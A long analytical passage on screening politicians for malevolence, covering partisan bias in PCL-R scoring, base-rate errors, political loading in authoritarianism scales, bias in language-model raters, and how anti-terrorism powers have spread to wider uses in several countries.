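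An unreliable score can still contain useful information. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* examines sex offenders whom American states wanted to keep confined after their prison sentences. Two experts working for the state agreed at only 0.40, and opposing experts at 0.43 to 0.52. Yet both the state's and the defence's experts would score a man who later misbehaved higher than one who did not about seven times in ten. A harsh assessor and a lenient one may therefore rank people in much the same order. That ranking could help a hospital decide whom to watch, but it doesn't help a candidate whom the harsh assessor has scored at 31.

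Defenders of the checklist accept part of the argument about rare events. *Death Is Different* (2020) repeats a group of critics' view that courts should not use the checklist in death-penalty cases to predict serious violence in prison. Olver and colleagues dispute much of the critics' evidence, but they concede that most predictions of physical violence in prison will be wrong because such violence is uncommon. They also oppose making yes-or-no predictions from any single instrument. A Fitness Board that excluded everyone with 30 points would do something very similar.

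Psychiatrists also often disagree about diagnoses in general. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases, so everyone who read a case had the same information. Two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55 per cent of the time. The doctors' diagnoses matched those agreed by senior psychiatrists in 66 per cent of assessments overall and in 72 per cent for a case of personality disorder. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often. The doctors had to choose among 30 disorders, which is harder than deciding whether someone has one particular trait, but a Board would have to assess people who were trying to make a good impression.

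### The experiment with paid experts

In Texas, opposing experts often score the same sex offender on the PCL-R before a court decides whether to confine him after his sentence. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports that the prosecution's experts gave about 24 points on average and the defence's about 18. But lawyers choose their own experts, so each side may have hired people who already tended to score high or low.

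*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes how Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training on the checklist to experts who would return a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and gave a short talk suited to that side. All the experts then scored the same offenders. The researchers had assigned them to sides at random, so any difference in scores between the two groups could not be due to lawyers choosing experts who already favoured their side.

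On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs, whereas ordinary error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, a tool that leaves less room for judgement.

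Neither experience nor attitudes towards sex offenders explained who was biased. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, a conference summary by Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), adds that experts knew such bias existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Public employees thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older experts blamed younger ones.

Still, not every expert showed bias toward the side that hired them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Experts on the same side also differed widely. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports that the prosecution's experts gave one offender scores from about 12 to 35.

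A three-point shift would greatly change Vos's chance of reaching 30. Suppose assessors who want to please the government score her 1.5 points too high, and those who want to please the opposition score her 1.5 points too low. With the larger measurement error, her chance of reaching 30 is about 30 per cent with the government's assessors and 12 per cent with the opposition's. The ratio, about 2.5, is close to the invented 2.7 above, but it applies only to a borderline candidate.

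The experiment involved sex offenders and lawyers, so we can't assume that party loyalty would have the same effect. The effect could be stronger, because members of a Fitness Board would depend on the government for their salaries, while the experts in the experiment only met a lawyer for a quarter of an hour. It could be weaker if somebody neutral appointed the board members. Olver and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 36 offenders that found no sign of bias towards either side, possibly because courts had appointed many of the experts.

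A recent German experiment had a more mixed result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's account of sexual abuse was credible. Participants were told they had been hired by the defence, by a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or by the court. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's account than those working for the prosecution's side. Asking participants to compare competing explanations in a table did not reduce this bias.

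The participants, many of them students, received only a small voucher or course credit, so they were under little pressure. Even so, the result suggests that comparing scores might not reveal all of a Board's bias. Two candidates could both score 24 while one's report emphasized charm and the other's emphasized manipulation, and journalists would quote the reports.

### The people who pass

When the Board tests 10,000 people, 1 per cent of whom are malevolent, 9,415 pass, including ten who are malevolent. If the test misses malevolent people at random, a pass is quite reassuring, because it lowers the chance that someone is malevolent from one in 100 to about one in 940.

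But the test may not miss people at random. The ten who pass could be the most patient and charming, whom supporters of testing fear most. The Board's claim to catch 90 per cent of malevolent people would still be true, but its testing would help the most dangerous ones by removing their cruder rivals.

There is some evidence that manipulative people can lower their scores. Olver and colleagues cite a study of male prisoners in which the more callous and manipulative men were better at hiding antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores on several tests of risk. They also cite a review in which checklist scores based only on files predicted antisocial behaviour better than scores based on files and interviews (0.60 against 0.52 standard deviations). This supports relying on records alone, but the difference is small, and a politician who has carefully avoided complaints may have a file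 with nothing useful in it.

A malevolent politician who passes the test is in a stronger position than if nobody had tested him. If a former colleague says that he enjoys humiliating people, he can point to his certificate and call her a liar. A trusted test can make a false belief common knowledge as easily as a true one, and party delegates who privately thought he was a sadist might start to doubt their own judgement. Publishing the error rate may not help much, because nobody knows which ten of the 9,415 certificates are wrong.

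### What a wrong rejection costs

Supporters of screening can reply that wrongly rejecting a few candidates does little harm, because somebody else can do the job. This is often true for an employer. Suppose 200 qualified people apply for one post at a laboratory that handles deadly viruses. The Board's test would flag about twelve of them, roughly ten of whom would be harmless. The laboratory would still have about 188 applicants and would probably hire someone about as good. The ten harmless applicants could apply elsewhere, provided the laboratory kept their results private and other employers did not use the same test.

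If every laboratory uses the test, though, the same people may fail it everywhere. One wrong result would then bar someone from the profession, much as a wrong entry on China's register of people with severe mental disorders can affect a person for years.

The reply is weaker for elected office because voters do not see candidates as interchangeable. If the Board rejects Vos, the dockworkers cannot simply choose another candidate with her record, her reputation and her knowledge of their dispute. A small party might also be less able than a large one to recover from losing one leader.

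The 2024 forum post on measuring malevolence suggests testing politicians at several stages of their careers, which would increase the risk of wrongly flagging harmless ones. If a harmless politician takes five tests with 95 per cent specificity and independent errors, her chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the specificity for her party is 85 per cent, it is about 56 per cent. If errors tend to recur in the same people, fewer harmless politicians will fail at some point, but those who do may fail repeatedly.

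Supporters could still argue that keeping out a future Stalin justifies rejecting five or six harmless people for every malevolent one, which is the Board's ratio at a 1 per cent base rate. This argument is strongest for the few posts in which one person could kill thousands and many others could do the work equally well. It is much weaker for a parliament of several hundred members, few of whom could do anything comparable on their own. It also leaves out the combined effect of the rejections. If most of the people wrongly rejected belong to one party, the rejections can change who governs, and that harms millions of people who never took the test.

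The test would do less harm if a flag led to an investigation instead of a rejection. Investigators could check whether any of the 585 flagged people had threatened staff, falsified accounts or abused someone in their care, and clear those with no such history. This would help only if the investigators looked for new evidence instead of just rereading the assessor's report. They would also have to keep the flags secret and finish before the election, because clearing a candidate afterwards would be too late to help them win.

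## Political bias in tests of authoritarian and malevolent character

A questionnaire can be biased even if a computer adds up everyone's answers in the same way, because somebody still has to write the statements, choose the people to try them on and name the trait they are supposed to measure. Since 1950 psychologists have been trying to measure authoritarianism, roughly a readiness to submit to strong leaders and to punish people who do not conform. They still disagree about how far their scales measure character rather than political opinion. Anyone who wrote an official test for fanaticism would face the same difficulty.

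### The F-scale and its successor

In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), the philosopher Theodor Adorno and three psychologists tried to explain the appeal of fascism. They used a questionnaire called the F-scale (F for fascism) to ask people how strongly they agreed with statements like "secret plots control much of our lives". They concluded that authoritarians submit to people above them, dominate people below them, and are mainly or only conservatives.

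The sociologist Edward Shils objected in 1954 that *The Authoritarian Personality* had missed authoritarians on the left, above all Communists. A rigid and vengeful Communist could score low on its questionnaire because the statements sounded conservative to him. The researchers' choice of labels supports Shils. Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, mention that early drafts of the book called the opposite of the authoritarian "the revolutionary personality", later renamed "the democratic personality". Many revolutionaries, however, have had no interest in democracy.

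The psychologist Bob Altemeyer replaced the F-scale in 1981 with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authorities, aggression on their behalf and attachment to convention. One of its statements is that old-fashioned values still show the best way to live. Altemeyer used "right-wing" to mean support for whatever authorities are established in a person's society, so a loyal Stalinist in Moscow counted as right-wing. Studies in the former Soviet Union found that people who scored high on authoritarianism tended to support the Communist government. This is good evidence that such scales measure something besides conservatism.

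In the United States, however, right-wing authoritarianism is hard to separate from social conservatism. Costello and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two in a sample of 834 people recruited to match the American population by age, sex and ethnicity. This means the two scores share about 56 per cent of their variation. An official who screened American candidates with a right-wing authoritarianism scale would mostly find social conservatives.

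### A scale for the left

Altemeyer also wrote a scale for left-wing authoritarianism, found that hardly anyone scored above its midpoint, and compared the trait to the Loch Ness monster. Costello and colleagues reply that the midpoint is a poor cutoff, because even real authoritarians will score low on a scale made of very extreme statements.

The researchers started again with 108 statements, tried successive versions on more than 7,000 people in six samples, and kept 39. These cover overthrowing and punishing the powerful, contempt for conservatives and tradition, and censorship from above. In the sample of 834 people, those with higher scores were more willing to excuse harm to political opponents (a correlation of 0.71) and to accept autocratic rule by their own side (0.52). The correlations for the right-wing scale were 0.48 and 0.41.

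These numbers do not show that the left is worse. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by two to one in that sample, and Costello and colleagues say this probably favoured their scale. Some of the agreement is also built into the scale, since one of its 39 statements is that the assassination of a few Republican politicians "wouldn't be the end of the world". The scale also predicted who had taken part in violence during the 2020 protests against police killings, while the right-wing scale did not. But only 19 people had taken part, and the protests were for a left-wing cause. A study of the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 would probably have favoured the right-wing scale.

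One experiment shows more clearly what the scales add to a plain question about politics. About 500 participants each chose eleven puzzles for a stranger, who would supposedly win $35 by solving them all within ten minutes. Participants first saw an invented Facebook post that made the stranger look left-wing or right-wing. They gave political allies puzzles that would take about 9.7 minutes and opponents puzzles that would take 13.7, too long for most opponents to win the prize. On each scale, high scorers favoured allies more strongly. But after the researchers accounted for how left-wing or right-wing each participant was, the left-wing scale kept only about a fifth of its predictive power and the right-wing scale almost none.

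Two Serbian researchers, Marija Petrović and Milica Ninković, doubt that the left-wing scale measures authoritarianism. Hedrih (2025), in *Does left-wing authoritarianism need to be re-examined?*, reports that they developed their own scale for a formerly communist country and tested it on samples of 546 and 655 people. Support for censoring right-wing ideas and rejection of tradition were both associated with lower general authoritarianism. They concluded that both their scale and the American one capture radical left-wing ideas more than authoritarianism.

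This is a serious criticism, but it depends on having a neutral measure for comparison. One of their measures concerned how people think children should be raised, and a preference for obedient children can reflect religion or social class. The part of their scale about violently overthrowing the system did correlate with authoritarian aggression, as Costello's account predicts. Conway, McFarland and colleagues suggest in *The curious case of left-wing authoritarianism* that both camps may be partly right, because a group's norms can conflict with whatever makes its members authoritarian. A domineering person in a movement that prizes tolerance may learn to give tolerant answers.

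### Statements that measure opinions

Costello and colleagues tried to exclude statements that only measured left-wing ideology, but several of the statements they kept come close to doing so, and their flaws differ.

| Problem | Statement on the left-wing scale | Who could get a high score without being authoritarian | A more neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy view | "University authorities are right to ban hateful speech from campus." | Someone who wants one narrow rule and opposes all other censorship | The authorities should silence people whose opinions offend me. |
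| Cultural taste | "There is nothing wrong with Bible camps." (Disagreeing raises the score.) | A secular parent who dislikes the camps but would never ban them | Parents should be free to choose camps that teach beliefs I reject. (Disagreeing raises the score.) |
| Named enemy | "Most rich Wall Street executives deserve to be thrown in prison." | Someone who thinks they committed fraud and wants them tried | Leaders of the groups I most oppose belong in prison, with or without a trial. |
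| View of the situation | "The current system is beyond repair." | A democrat living under a dictatorship | If my side loses a fair election, it should take power by force. |

The scale's correlation with social conservatism depends heavily on wording. The part about conservatives and tradition correlated at −0.65, sharing 42 per cent of its variation with social conservatism, while the part about censorship correlated at −0.12, sharing about 1 per cent.

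When a test is used officially, neutral statements are easier to answer dishonestly. A candidate can easily see that he should not endorse prison without trial, but he may still give his honest view of Wall Street. Changing the names in a statement is not enough to make it neutral. *Shining the Light on Left-Wing Authoritarianism in Austria, Germany, and Switzerland* replaced "Wall Street executives" with "bankers" and "Republican politicians" with "right-wing politicians". The statements then made sense in German, but they still applied only to enemies of the left.

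Researchers also have to check that equally authoritarian people are equally likely to agree with a statement, whatever their politics. Suppose they match left-wing and right-wing people by their answers to the other statements on a neutral scale. If 60 per cent of the left-wing people agree with the statement about Wall Street and only 30 per cent of the matched right-wing people do, the gap probably reflects their opinion of bankers, and the statement should be removed. Tests for dark traits need the same check. For example, a person's sadism score on the Short Dark Tetrad depends partly on whether they enjoy violent sports, which may be more popular in towns that favour one party than in towns that favour the other.

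Costello and colleagues warn that scores on the left-wing and right-wing scales are probably not interchangeable, so a Fitness Board could not give each candidate the scale for his own side and apply one cutoff to everybody.

### The reversed result about "psychoticism"

In 2012 Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi published an article in the American Journal of Political Science arguing that personality traits do not cause political attitudes. They also reported that people high in "psychoticism" were more conservative. The psychologist Hans Eysenck used this word for a mixture of impulsiveness, tough-mindedness and disregard for rules, not for psychosis. People score higher on his questionnaire if they say they would take drugs with strange or dangerous effects, or if they disagree that it is better to follow society's rules than to go their own way. It would therefore be odd if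 high scorers were unusually conservative.

Steven Ludeke, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, noticed the oddity that July. The article's link to its data did not work, so his supervisor, Colin DeYoung, wrote to ask Hatemi whether the political attitudes might be coded backwards. Hatemi replied that the directions were right. He found the opposite result "weird", because he thought of psychoticism as authoritarian and militaristic. DeYoung asked for the data for months but never received it. Hatemi says that DeYoung and Ludeke offended the people who controlled the data, while DeYoung says he never corresponded with them.

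In 2013 a journal asked Ludeke to review a new manuscript anonymously. He recognised the same surprising pattern and called it unbelievable. The journal rejected the manuscript, but PLOS ONE published it in 2015 with the error still in it. Because PLOS ONE has an open-data policy, Ludeke could finally check the numbers, and he found the opposite pattern. He and a colleague, Stig Rasmussen, wrote a paper about the mistake and submitted it to the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology. The editor sent it to Hatemi for review, and corrections soon followed.

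The correction to the 2012 article, quoted by Retraction Watch, states that the interpretation of the political items was "exactly reversed". People higher in psychoticism were more liberal, while those higher in neuroticism or more eager to present themselves as virtuous, traits the article had linked with liberals, were more conservative. The authors traced the mistake to a faulty codebook for data from separate American and Australian surveys. In *Corrigendum to the nature of the relationship between personality*, which corrects a related 2010 paper, they thank the journal for alerting them to a possible coding error, though DeYoung had asked about one three years earlier.

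The error affected four papers, which by 2016 had 45, 34, 6 and 2 citations. Hatemi told Retraction Watch that none of the papers "actually give a damn about whether it's plus or minus", since they were about causes. The sign of the correlations may not have mattered to the papers' main argument, but other researchers had reason to care about it. The 2010 paper reported correlations of about 0.5 with religious attitudes and 0.6 with sexual attitudes, which are very large for research on personality and politics.

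Nobody has shown that political bias caused the mistake, but expectations probably helped it survive. The authors had written that they expected high scorers to be more conservative, and the reviewers evidently did not find the result strange enough to stop publication. Some conservatives were equally uncritical of the correction. The New York Post ran a headline announcing that, according to science, liberals were the psychotic ones. But the corrected result is weak evidence about anyone's character, because questions about drugs and society's rules are partly questions about conservative values. Asking people whether they would slip a dangerous drug into someone else's drink as a joke would be a better test of callousness.

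### Dark traits and ideology

Psychopathy and psychoticism are different traits, but people easily confuse them. One reader of Retraction Watch's report cited a study of psychopathic traits among Republicans as a sign that the original result might have been right after all.

Research on dark traits does not clearly favor conservatives or liberals. A 2014 study linked conservatism with higher psychopathy and liberalism with lower Machiavellianism. In *Associations Among Dimensions of Political Ideology and Dark Tetrad Personality Features*, Bardeen and Michel measured economic and social views separately in two American samples, of 579 and 597 adults. Machiavellianism was highest among people who were economically conservative and socially liberal.

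*Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that may help explain this. People with stronger dark traits tended to care more about their own success and independence, and less about tradition and other people's welfare. Such a person might well want low taxes and few rules about drugs or sex. A single left-right scale would hide this pattern because the economic and social views partly cancel out.

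Dark traits may also affect how people pursue their politics more than which side they choose. In PsyPost's *Dark Triad traits and entitlement linked to both authoritarian political correctness and white nationalist beliefs*, the researcher Jordan Moss says that people high in psychopathy may use more aggressive methods to pursue whatever ideal they hold. But political associations differ by trait. PsyPost's *Narcissists are actually less likely to endorse left-wing authoritarianism, study finds* describes a negative link between narcissism and left-wing authoritarianism.

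Even a small difference between parties' average scores would matter to a Fitness Board, because the ratio between the shares of members flagged grows as the cutoff rises. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one party's members average 0.2 standard deviations higher than the other's. A cutoff that flags 2.3 per cent of the lower-scoring party will flag about 3.6 per cent of the higher-scoring one, which is more than one and a half times the share. The Board would get the same figures if the two parties' members were equally malevolent and a few politically loaded statements in the test had raised one party's average by 0.2 standard deviations.

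### Language models as raters

A language model could rate people from their messages or speeches without asking them loaded questions, but its ratings would still be biased if the people who taught it to recognise extremism were biased. If the students who labelled its training examples found threats against bankers amusing and threats against journalists frightening, the model would probably learn to rate those threats differently too. It would then apply the students' judgement to millions of people, so consistently that people could mistake the ratings for objective ones.

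Researchers have often found that chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. This is a reason to suspect bias in how they would rate other people, but it does not demonstrate it. A left-leaning chatbot might still assess left-wing threats fairly, as a left-leaning judge might.

A more direct test is to give the model pairs of messages that differ only in the party they name. In one, the writer might want to burn down the Republican office, and in the other, the Democratic office. If the model calls 60 per cent of the threats against one party extremist and 40 per cent of the matching threats against the other, the difference must come from the party's name. A model that passes this test could still be inaccurate, because it could be equally wrong about both parties. Its ratings might also be skewed by slang, religious phrases or topics that are more common on one side.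 Researchers would therefore need to test it on real messages as well, with raters from both parties.

### When one side really is more dangerous

A fair test can flag more people on one political side than the other. In Germany in 1932, a good test of willingness to murder political opponents would surely have flagged more Nazis than Social Democrats. Adjusting the test to flag equal numbers would have hidden the greater danger from the Nazis.

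Some psychologists believe that the left and right also differ in lasting ways. In *The Politics of Fear*, Jost, Stern and colleagues (2017) reviewed 134 samples with nearly 370,000 people in 16 countries, and defended the view that a need to reduce threat is more closely tied to conservatism. Critics consider the evidence for such differences weak, narrow and perhaps dependent on context. Costello and colleagues found that left-wing authoritarians tended to be anxious and easily upset, which earlier research had not found in right-wing authoritarians. Circumstances can also change who gives authoritarian answers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people on the left as well as the right endorsed statements about submitting to authority.

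When researchers gave the left and right matching tasks, the differences were often small. Costello and colleagues asked left-leaning participants whether the government should ban a speech by a militia supporter, and right-leaning ones whether it should ban a speech by a communist. On a scale from 1 (definitely ban) to 4 (definitely not), the averages were 2.95 and 2.97. In another sample, the two sides differed in political intolerance by only 0.08 standard deviations, and in the puzzle experiment they treated their opponents about equally badly. The participants were online volunteers, so these results cannot show how common such attitudes are among voters, let alone politicians. In PsyPost's *Large study indicates left-wing authoritarianism exists*, Costello says the work does not show that the two kinds of authoritarianism are equally common or dangerous, and asks readers not to use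 it "to score political points".

To show that a difference between parties is real, researchers would have to compare scores with later misconduct. Suppose a test gives high scores to 8 per cent of one party's candidates and 4 per cent of the other's. If candidates with the same score later misbehaved about equally often in both parties, the test would probably be measuring the same thing in both, and the first party's higher rate would be a real warning. If high scorers in the first party misbehaved much less often than candidates with the same scores in the second, the test would overstate the danger in the first party.

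Both parties should agree on the list of misconduct before anyone takes the test, because otherwise each will want to count the offences its opponents commit most. Investigators would also have to scrutinize both parties equally, because selective enforcement could make a biased test seem accurate.

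## How powers made for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction spread

Even a fair and accurate test could do harm if a later government used it on people it was never meant for. Supporters would confine tests for malevolence to a few powerful posts, and Bostrom's case for preventive policing covers only acts that almost everyone condemns. Legislatures have granted many powers against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction with similarly narrow uses in mind. Some of those powers have since been used far more widely, for several different reasons. Wider use does not always mean political persecution, since a power meant for terrorists can be used on drug dealers without harming dissenters.

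### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

When Carol Anne Bond of Pennsylvania learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly dusted the woman's letterbox, front doorknob and car door handles with a toxic chemical. The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. They used a 1998 law that carries out a treaty concerned with "terrorists and rogue states", in the words of The New York Times. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

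The prosecutors hardly had to stretch the law. Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that it bans the possession or use of toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The treaty's wording is broad with good reason, since a fixed list of poisons would let people evade the ban by inventing new ones. People drafting a law against malevolence would face the same choice, because a narrow definition would miss the clever offenders they most fear, while a broad one would also cover a jealous wife like Bond.

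The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond in 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Six justices held that Congress had not meant the law to cover a simple assault. The other three thought its words plainly covered what she had done, but sided with her on constitutional grounds. Her case went to the Supreme Court twice. Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) recounts that an appeal court at first held that she had no right to raise her constitutional objection. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that few people are prosecuted under this law, so her case is evidence that broad wording permits odd uses, but not that such uses are common.

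### Secret searches for drugs

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, let federal agents search a home or office secretly and tell the owner later. The Justice Department said it needed these "delayed-notice" warrants to investigate terrorists without tipping them off, according to an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, republished by ZNetwork. The article and the annual reports of the Administrative Office of the US Courts give the share of warrant requests for each kind of crime.

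| Fiscal year | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76% | 0.9% |
| 2011 | 75% | 0.5% |
| 2012 | 82% | 0.6% |
| 2013 | 84% | 0.5% |

Over these years the number of requests nearly tripled, from about 4,000 to more than 11,000, while requests in terrorism cases rose only from 37 to 51. Drug cases still accounted for 83 per cent of requests in 2014. Terrorism is much rarer than drug dealing, so a tool kept for terrorism cases goes unused most of the time unless agents also use it for other crimes.

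These agents were following the rules. The public heard an argument about terrorism, but Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* points out that the power Congress passed covered every federal offence from the start, down to student loan cases, and that the Justice Department admitted in 2003 to using it in cases unrelated to terrorism. A judge also has to approve each warrant, and secrecy can stop drug dealers as well as terrorists from destroying evidence.

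A Fitness Board's powers might spread in the same way. If the board had to examine only forty people a year, its assessors would have little to do between elections, and a minister would soon notice that they could also examine judges at little extra cost.

### Freezing an Icelandic bank

On 8 October 2008, during the financial crisis, the British Treasury froze the assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank with many British savers. UK Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) records that officials made the order at 10:00, it took effect at 10:10, and Parliament received it at noon. JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008) put the frozen assets at nearly $4 billion, while *Iceland bank freeze ‘used anti-terror laws’* put them at £4 billion. The UK Treasury (2008) explained that Iceland's government was using the bank's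 assets to protect only Icelandic savers, at great cost to British ones.

The power came from the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, another law passed soon after the September attacks. More than 80,000 people, about a quarter of Iceland's population, signed a petition saying they were not terrorists. A commentator on Lib Dem Voice replied that the relevant part of the act never mentions terrorism. It lets the Treasury freeze assets if a foreign person or government is likely to damage the British economy, and Iceland's government arguably was. The order was therefore lawful, and ministers probably chose the act because it worked in ten minutes. Politicians facing a dangerous rival shortly before an election would also be in a hurry, and would use whatever power was available.

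Here the power did not spread much further. The Treasury revoked the order in 2009. It later used the same power against Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, the suspects in the murder of the Russian defector Alexander Litvinenko in London. *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2018* cites a threat to life, which is close to what the public would have expected the act to cover.

### Councils that followed families

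British governments usually defended the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. But the act let local councils authorise their own staff to follow people secretly, for offences as small as littering. In early 2008 Poole council watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks because it wrongly suspected them of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school.

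Parliament had let hundreds of public bodies, each with its own small problems to solve, decide when to use surveillance, so no minister made the decision to spy on this family. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 surveillance operations by 372 councils in two years. With so many users, abuses will happen regularly even if councils generally use good judgement. If each council had only a 5 per cent chance of misusing the power in a given year, about 19 would misuse it each year on average.

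A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance of Paton's family had been unlawful. Since 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and in most cases they may use it only for offences that carry at least six months in prison.

### Navalny and the "LGBT movement"

A government can also leave a power as it is and change who counts as a terrorist or extremist. This is more dangerous for dissenters than extending the power to drug dealers or bankers, because the government can define those terms to include its opponents.

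Russia's 2002 extremism law originally covered incitement of social hatred only when it was linked to violence, but later amendments removed that condition. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the Anti-Corruption Foundation extremist. The foundation was known for its videos about officials' hidden wealth, and its founder, Alexei Navalny, was President Vladimir Putin's best-known opponent. Prosecutors said it used liberal slogans as a cover for destabilising the country and preparing a revolution. Days before the ruling, and three months before a parliamentary election, Putin had signed a law that barred people involved in extremist organisations from running for parliament. Together, the ruling and the law excluded members of the opposition in the same way that a bar on malevolent candidates would exclude dangerous people. Navalny was sentenced to 19 years for extremism in 2023 and died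 in prison in 2024. In 2025 a court imprisoned three of his lawyers for taking part in an extremist organisation.

In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" in a closed hearing, after the Justice Ministry accused it of inciting social and religious discord. No organisation of that name existed, so nobody could defend it in court, and people accused of belonging to it could not prove that they didn't. Within months a court jailed a woman for five days for wearing rainbow-coloured earrings.

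### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Russia's courts seldom defy the Kremlin, so its record is weak evidence of what the same labels do in a democracy. Britain's ban on the protest group Palestine Action is a better test, though a harder case because the group did commit crimes. Its members damaged arms companies' property, and in June 2025 they broke into the Brize Norton air base and damaged two planes. *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026) reports the Home Office's argument that the group's escalating attacks, above all a 2024 raid on the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, amounted to terrorism. Under British law, serious damage to property for a political cause can be terrorism even if nobody intended to endanger life.

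Huda Ammori, who co-founded Palestine Action, replied in court that only three of its 385 actions over five years had met the legal definition of terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Two Jewish organisations told the same court that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, and that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. A group of pro-Palestinian Jewish organisations said this misrepresented the evidence.

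The ban made it a crime to support Palestine Action. Between July 2025 and June 2026 police made more than 3,600 arrests linked to such support, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001. The other terrorism arrests since 2001 average fewer than 300 a year. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reports that many of those arrested were pensioners, and mentions a priest and a military veteran. The most serious offences of support carry up to 14 years in prison, but most people who only hold a placard face a lesser charge with a maximum of six months. More than 700 prosecutions were due to go ahead after a court upheld the ban in June, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026).

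Three High Court judges found the ban unlawful in February 2026, and five Court of Appeal judges reversed them in June. The Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, wrote that Palestine Action openly promotes "unlawful violence that amounts to terrorism", according to Xinhua's *Britain court upholds ban on Palestine Action as terrorist group*. The Supreme Court heard a further appeal in November and reserved its decision. The legal commentator Green observes in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* (2026) that the June ruling combined an already broad law with broad powers for ministers.

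The government may well be right that the worst of these attacks were terrorism, but it could already prosecute saboteurs for burglary and criminal damage. Much of what the ban added was the power to arrest people who had not damaged anything.

### NSPM-7 and its list of indicators

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, or NSPM-7, on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Its text, published as Federal Register's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), justifies a new strategy by that murder, two attempts on Trump's own life, a shooting at an immigration office in Dallas and a reported rise of more than 1,000 per cent in attacks on immigration officers. It blames a movement that calls itself anti-fascist and names the "common threads" behind the violence:

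- anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity
- support for overthrowing the US government
- extremism on migration, race and gender
- hostility towards people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality

Read literally, the list describes the motives of violent people and does not tell agents to investigate everyone who dislikes capitalism. But the memorandum tells the FBI's counter-terrorism task forces to intervene before violence happens, and to investigate the funders and employees of organisations that help the perpetrators. Like an official screening for fanaticism, an agent who has to identify terrorists before they act may have little evidence except people's opinions.

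NSPM-7 creates no new powers. *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026), a report by the campaign group Free Press, acknowledges this even though it calls the memorandum a blueprint for suppressing dissent. American law also has no procedure for designating a domestic group as terrorist, although Trump had purported to designate antifa, a loose collection of far-left militants, three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute, called both the antifa designation and NSPM-7 "ungrounded in fact and law". Critics argue that the memorandum changes whom agents investigate, which can matter as much as a new law.

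The best-known prosecution followed a protest on 4 July 2025 outside the Prairieland immigration detention centre in Texas, where protesters set off fireworks and a former Marine reservist named Benjamin Song shot and wounded a police officer. Prosecutors charged most of the group with terrorism offences that autumn. In June 2026 Song was sentenced to 100 years in prison and seven others to between 30 and 70 years each. The US Department of Justice's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026) calls the attack planned and far from peaceful protest. Defence lawyers said that nobody had planned an ambush and denied that the defendants had any ties to antifa.

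Any government would have prosecuted Song, but the other defendants' sentences are more worrying. *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Moving a Box* (Sledge, 2026) describes a man whose crime was to move a box of antifascist pamphlets, which prosecutors treated as concealing evidence. A prosecutor told the court that "people with that kind of extremist beliefs need extra time in prison", according to *8 convicted in Texas immigration center shooting and protest are sentenced* (Associated Press, 2026). This is an argument for punishing people for their disposition as well as their acts.

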